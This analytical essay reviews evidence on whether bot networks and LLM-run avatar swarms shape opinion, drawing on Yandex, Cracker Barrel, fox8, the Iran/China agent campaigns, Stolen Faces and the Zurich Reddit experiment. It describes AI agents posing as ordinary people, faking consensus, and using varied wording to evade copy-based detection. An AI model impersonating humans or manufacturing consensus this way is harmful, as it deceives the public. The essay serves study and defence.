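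Real campaigns may often be mixed in this way. The network from China that Meta removed in 2023 mostly reshared posts by real American politicians and news outlets. Cyabra's *‘We Ain’t Buying It’* describes a US boycott of large retailers in November 2025 that real influencers started and fake accounts then amplified. Cyabra sells protection against such campaigns, so it has an interest in reporting them, but the pattern is plausible. For a mixed campaign, it is more useful to ask how many people would have joined without the bots than to ask whether the movement is fake.

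### When one event rouses people and bots

Posting order does not reliably distinguish a coordinated campaign from organic sharing, because bots can post first without influencing the people who post later. Suppose a minor news story draws 50 bot posts in its first minutes and 1,000 human posts over the day, while a major one draws 500 and 10,000. In both cases the bots post first because software reacts within seconds, and there are 20 human posts for each bot post. The number of early bot posts would predict the number of human posts perfectly even if removing all the bots changed nothing, because the size of the story determines both. The lead-lag test on software downloads was misleading for the same reason.

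Pacheco and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for groups trying to inflate cryptocurrency prices. In December 2017, the prices of three coins rose sharply after large volumes of synchronised tweets about them. But the tweets were about prices that were already moving, and the researchers say they can't attribute the rise to the tweets.

Researchers can separate the two explanations if something removes the bots for a reason unrelated to the topic. If human posts then fall too, the bots were probably encouraging them. In October 2026, many people thought this had just happened.

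### The strikes on Yandex

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. On 12 October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told a security forum in Warsaw that social media had become less hateful "because there were fewer bots" (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Others claimed that accounts supporting Trump's MAGA movement and the far-right German party AfD had gone quiet.

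The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to about 0.4% of its recent peak. But the chart doesn't include social bots posting on X. The "bots" it counts are mostly programs that read web pages for Yandex's search engine. ReputatioLab's *Yandex touché* (2026) puts automated requests at 99.6% of the network's normal web-page traffic, so the line on the chart falls whenever the servers stop.

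A second chart claimed that activity around the AfD had dropped by 30% and then 56%. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it with the words "if confirmed". ReputatioLab found that the chart had appeared earlier the same day on a Chinese forum, without an author or any data. Könnig (2026), in *AfD-Bots und Yandex*, compared the AfD with other parties and found that weekend counts had fallen for all four party terms checked. This is the right comparison because a quiet weekend affects every party, but the data are weak. The counts came from Grok, X's chatbot, and Könnig verified only the arithmetic.

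Graphika, a company that maps online communities, has better data in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, down 4% from 42,040 the Sunday before. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%.

That range is wide enough to include a 20% loss of posts, so it offers only weak reassurance. The number of active accounts is more informative. It fell from 1,037 to 1,022, and Graphika found that none of the communities named in the claims had lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. If a tenth of the AfD accounts had depended on Yandex's servers, about 100 should have disappeared, unless others became active on the same day. Graphika might still have missed bots outside the communities it maps.

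Other monitors reported mixed results. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that LetsData saw no interruption in the networks it tracks. A month later, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) described a Ukrainian study by CAT-UA, in which pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of five topics on both 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes halted whole data centres. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, independently of the others, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten.

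Even a real dip could have a cause other than bots. The first strike also disrupted Russian railways and the mobile operator MegaFon, so ordinary Kremlin supporters may have posted less, or posted about the strikes instead. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, which fits either explanation. Deilmann (2026) adds in *Gekaufte Mehrheit* that many pro-Kremlin networks operate from outside Russia.

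The strikes therefore can't serve as the missing experiment, because nobody has shown that they removed many bots from the Western communities in question. Many people still believed they had, and six of the posts making such claims had 6.3 million views between them. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's impressions that social media felt more pleasant. People who expect the bots to be gone are likely to notice an absence of hostile replies.

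### The Cracker Barrel logo

In August 2025 the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plain logo that left out the old man leaning against a barrel. Angry posts followed at once, and several firms later estimated how many were fake.

PeakMetrics, which analyses online conversations, sampled 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours of the Cracker Barrel backlash. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports the results. investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal on an estimate by consultants Cracker Barrel had hired, and Cyabra's *Cracker Barrel Backlash Amplified by Fake Profiles* gives another.

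| Firm | What it counted | Share it called bots or fakes |
|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | Posts on X in the first 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | The roughly 1,000 posts calling for a boycott | 49% |
| Cracker Barrel's consultants | Critical activity in the days after the announcement | 32–37% |
| Cyabra | Profiles in the conversation | 21% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the firms counted different things. For example, if 21 fake profiles post three times each and 79 real ones post once each, the fakes are 21% of the profiles but write 44% of the posts. Even if the figures are compatible, either could still be wrong.

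Fantozzi (2025) reports that PeakMetrics said bots usually write 20–30% of posts on controversial subjects. By the company's own standard, only about 15 to 25 percentage points of the 44.5% were unusual. Some posts in that normal range may also come from people whom the detector flagged by mistake. Suppose it flags 25% of human posts and catches 90% of bot posts. Correcting for those errors, as with bot scores, lowers 44.5% to 30%. If it instead flags 40% of human posts, the corrected share is 9%.

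An error rate that high is possible in this case. MarTech's *The real story behind Cracker Barrel's rebrand* reports that PeakMetrics pointed to duplicate messages from 70% of accounts as a sign of bots. People joining a boycott also copy one another's slogans, so a detector that relies on duplicates will make most of its mistakes during a popular backlash. To support their numbers, the firms would need to publish a sample of flagged accounts for others to check by hand.

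The new logo could have angered people and attracted bots at the same time. Cyabra's report says that the share price fell by about 10.5% "in parallel" with the fake activity, but the title of a later Cyabra post claims that fake profiles "engineered" the crisis. *Inauthentic Activity in the 2026 Retail Boycott Conversation* (2026), Cyabra's study of another set of boycotts, compared the tone of real and fake profiles. It classed 12.6% of profiles as inauthentic and found that the real ones were more negative, so it concluded that the anger was organic. Comparing tone is more useful than only counting fake profiles, but it can't rule out that the fake profiles had stirred up the real users earlier.

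Real people certainly acted. On 26 August Trump urged Cracker Barrel to bring back its old logo, and the shares rose by as much as 6.3%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). The company restored it the same day and thanked its guests for "sharing your voices". In November 2026, well after the old logo returned, Everything-PR's *Has Cracker Barrel Recovered?* (2026) put restaurant traffic down 6.1% and sales down 2.1%. The drop in traffic reflects decisions by real people, but the backlash may not explain it. Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*, reported at the time that the customers who loved the old logo had already stopped going.

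If fake accounts had a lasting effect here, it was most likely on the logo itself. Within a week of the launch, while the posts were still coming in, managers decided to drop the new logo, and fewer posts later would not have brought it back. But the falling share price and the president's post were probably enough to make the company give in even without the bots.

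## Do avatars run by language models change the answer?

Investigators have caught most campaigns because the accounts repeated something, such as a link, a slogan or a set of names. A language model can write a different comment for every account and answer anyone who replies, so evidence from older bots may understate what newer ones can do. In January 2026, 22 researchers made this case in the journal Science.

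### Swarms and synthetic consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to people's replies and to what the platform promotes, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Three members of the group, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, liken older botnets to a megaphone and a swarm to a social organism in an essay for general readers, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*.

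Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call synthetic consensus. Agents join many separate communities, express the same opinion in each community's style and like one another's posts. A reader then sees what look like unconnected people from different camps agreeing. This shifts the reader's perception of the consensus, and the researchers expect the reader's own opinion to follow.

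There is evidence for some of these steps. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans, and in which AI increased the output of propaganda without making it less credible. They also cite a laboratory study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that a language model's arguments can have a lasting effect, but the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the study did not include a fake majority.

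Other steps are forecasts. Nobody has observed thousands of agents coordinating without central direction, testing millions of versions of a message, or living in a community long enough to change its culture. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. The step from fake agreement to changed opinions has the least support. The article cites nothing for its claim that people follow their peers more than evidence. On the private network Magpie, where avatars moved beliefs slightly, people's beliefs and their perception of what the majority believed did not change together.

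Whether language models change the answer also depends largely on why the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues use it as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and cheaper, better writing might not have changed that.

### How swarms would alter the earlier results

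Persistence matters most for the view that false popularity fades. In the averaging model, opinion drifts back only once the operator stops pushing, so an operator who can afford to continue can prevent the drift. Votes work similarly. If 40% of newcomers choose the worse of two options, an operator could keep a false lead for that option constant by adding 20 fake votes for every 100 real ones, or a sixth of all new votes. The lead would shrink once the operator stopped, so this would not be lock-in, but it would look the same to readers of the page until the money ran out.

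Falling costs make this more realistic. *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, cites a co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs bot farms of synthetic influencers, who said an avatar video costs $1 to $3. At that price, a hundred videos a day would cost between $36,500 and about $110,000 a year, and written comments cost much less.

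A comment that responded sensibly to a discussion used to be better evidence of a real person than a like, because it was harder to fake. If language models make comments almost as easy to fake as likes, readers who know this should discount them too, as signalling theory predicts, but other readers will trust them too much.

In simulations by Keijzer and Mäs, a very active bot changed its contacts' beliefs so much that they lost touch with everyone else. A bot that never changed its own beliefs could not avoid this, but one that adapted to replies might, if it noticed it was losing people. Adapting might also have helped the avatars on Magpie, which posted prepared messages and never answered anyone. These are guesses, because no experiment has compared adaptive and scripted avatars in the same community.

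Varied text would mainly support the third view, that present methods can't measure the effect. A swarm whose accounts had fewer links, hashtags and phrases in common would look more like a crowd of independent people, so studies of the effects of bots would miss more of those accounts.

### What the cited simulation found

Schroeder and colleagues cite *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that agents can infiltrate communities and win followers. The study builds on the feed model by Lou, Flammini and Menczer to compare tactics. Infiltration, in which bots gain followers within the community, was the tactic most likely to make low-quality posts go viral. Flooding the network with such posts added to the harm, while targeting influential or vulnerable people reduced it. In Stuff's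 *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026), Filippo Menczer, who worked on both the simulation and the Science article, also describes infiltration as by far the most effective tactic.

The simulation contains no language models, and the researchers set how many people follow the bots. It shows what could happen once bots have an audience, but it can't show that better writing would attract one. It measures the quality of the posts in circulation, so it doesn't directly show what people believe or what they think the majority believes.

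*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a newer simulation that comes closer to the swarm argument. Schroeder ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial platform that records which agents saw which posts and how their beliefs changed afterwards. Because Schroeder configured those beliefs, the changes depend on assumptions about influence, as in the older opinion models. Such a platform is more useful for testing detectors, since its operators know which accounts belong to the campaign.

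### Four cases

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer described fox8, an early language-model botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts. The accounts appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites, and they replied to and reshared one another's posts. Yang and Menczer found them because some had mistakenly posted the chatbot's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model". They did not measure the botnet's effect on opinion.

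In April 2026 the New York Times reported on 304 TikTok accounts that showed AI-generated Trump supporters, mostly attractive young men and women. Researchers at Purdue University and the security company Alethea found about 20 more on several platforms. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, some posts had more than 500,000 views, and Trump reposted at least one avatar. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought the volume of videos was meant to give "a false sense of a majority opinion".

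TikTok disagreed about the purpose. It reviewed the 304 accounts, found no sign of a covert influence operation, concluded that they were spammers seeking engagement and said it was removing them. Even so, a spammer who copies whatever attracts Trump supporters can make them look more numerous without caring about politics. But nobody measured whether viewers changed their opinions or their idea of what most people think. The Star also notes that bots may have inflated the engagement.

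*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in the New York Times that September, described something closer to a swarm. State-backed groups in Iran and China and two private companies in Israel had used freely available Chinese models to build agents that opened fake accounts and posted from them with little human involvement. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the investigation, reports that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

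One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, let its agents comment on discussions of the coming national election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research and did not run influence campaigns. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Sellek had a reason to play down the results, and a US official spoke of thousands of accounts. If his figures are right, each working account cost about ten times the purchase price, so an operator that can generate unlimited text may still be short of accounts. The published reports include no measure of opinion for any of these campaigns.

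The fourth case had the largest visible audience. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026) traced 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that posted videos of real influencers with AI voices and redrawn lips, mostly about Canada's trade war with the United States. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. The network grew from three active accounts posting a total of two videos a day to 157 accounts posting a total of 108 a day.

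The average video had about 6,900 plays, but one invented story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, accounted for 5.1 million plays, or 23% of the total. The total also doesn't equal the number of viewers, since one person can watch many videos and bots can inflate the counter. The network's TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States.

Even if every play was genuine, the network promoted conflicting messages. Altered videos show the creator Andrei Jikh saying in one reel that Canada's economy is collapsing and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Steel and colleagues do not know what the network was for, and they do not report any effect on Canadians' views. Researchers could have looked for one with a survey linked to viewers' feeds, like the one Gregory Eady's team used to study the Russian accounts of 2016.

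### Finding bots that vary their words

The avatars posing as Trump supporters shared captions word for word, including "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!" Steel and colleagues found the network they reported by following the same formats, titles and typing errors from one account to the next. These operators used AI to make faces and voices but still copied a great deal. If swarms of the predicted kind were already common, investigators should be finding fewer copied phrases.

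This doesn't show that better-disguised networks are rare, because investigators who search for copying will find the networks that copy. Yang and Menczer's 2023 search for the chatbot's refusals had the same limit, because it could find only operators who had failed to delete them. They also found that software for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from people in practice.

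Signs other than wording may stay useful for detection longer. In tests on older Twitter data, Katyal found that an account's age and activity distinguished bots far better than its text did. For the stolen videos, Steel and colleagues compared the pixels of one altered reel with those of the original. On a scale where 1 means identical, the match was 0.90 for the hair and 0.84 for the eyes, but only 0.61 for the mouth, which the software had redrawn. The comparison is strong evidence that someone altered the video, but it requires finding the original.

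Automatic labels did much worse, with TikTok's AI label catching only 4% of the videos that the network had built from real creators' footage. Researchers who read the comments on the Trump avatars thought many users believed they were watching real people. Comments are weak evidence, though, because people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting, and bots may have written some of the comments.

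To test the swarm argument, researchers need people who don't know they are dealing with avatars, and a record of whether those people change their minds. One research team tried this on Reddit without asking users for consent.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with millions of members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, even partly, they can award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there, posting them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

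In a draft summary of the results, the team compared three ways of writing the comments by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users of the forum | about 3% |
| Model trained on comments that had earned deltas | about 9% |
| Model that saw only the post | about 17% |
| Model that also received the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | about 18% |

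The language models were three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users. Giving them personal details about the poster, which a second model had guessed from the poster's earlier contributions, made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that a swarm's power would come from tailoring messages to each reader.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The models' invented identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers argued that telling people would have spoiled the test and that the risk of AI persuasion was serious enough to justify breaking the rule. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the company threatened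 legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The results exist only as a draft, and outsiders can't check the data. It is also unclear how much of the models' persuasiveness came from argument and how much from invented experience, because a false claim to have worked with trauma victims gives a comment authority that an honest user may lack. A delta records what a poster said soon after reading, on a forum for people willing to change their minds, and nobody asked the posters again a month later.

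The models in the experiment tried to win over a poster by argument. The researchers did not stage a crowd of agents to make an opinion look popular, so even a perfect version would not have tested synthetic consensus. The experiment does suggest that people will engage with an undisclosed AI and sometimes credit it with changing their minds, at least when they have asked for arguments.

### More output than proven influence

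Sceptics accept that language models can persuade but doubt that operators can get people to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds the laboratory evidence impressive. In a June 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, covering nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But he looks for the same effect in the 2026 US midterm elections and can't find it.

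His best example is a campaign that had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every 1,000 people contacted. If each of those conversations moved a person by ten points on a 100-point scale, average opinion among the people contacted would move by about 0.02 to 0.03 points.

Tadepalli's argument from the election result is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Many other things affect an election, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. AI-made advertisements also don't pretend to be independent citizens, so their failure is weak evidence about avatars. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2024 elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more general reason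 for doubt, arguing that mass persuasion is hard, that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and that voters' circumstances matter more than AI-made content.

Known influence operations fit this pattern. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject got above the second level of a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that influence operations were using AI to produce more material, much of it of low quality, with little sign of a larger real audience. A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to invent a research institute, with papers and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear, but its posts also reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

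DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, agrees that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Such work saves staff time and can make a campaign more competent without giving it a larger audience.

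The sceptics' evidence comes from campaigns that platforms and researchers have exposed. These may be less skilful than the ones that escaped detection, so their failures can't show that every campaign fails. They do shift the burden of proof to supporters of the swarm argument, because those supporters have yet to produce a case in which avatars changed what a population believed.

A campaign may also succeed without changing beliefs. In December 2026, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University explained in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) how they had measured Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about President Zelenskyy's wealth, such as a million-dollar shopping trip to Cartier by his wife. For 11 of these stories, they calculated the share of all X posts about Zelenskyy that contained a word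 linked to the story, such as "Cartier" or "yacht".

This method avoids the problem that spoiled the lead-lag tests. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign did, so the later posts must trace back to the invented story. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up an average of 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy. This figure presumably includes posts that mocked or corrected the story, and it does not show how long the attention lasted.

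Linvill argues that such a shift can matter without persuading anyone, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what people believe. This would distort perceived consensus among a small, powerful audience, though the study did not collect policymakers' views. Storm-1516 mostly paid influencers who already had followers and did not depend on a swarm to reach people. A new avatar starts with no followers.
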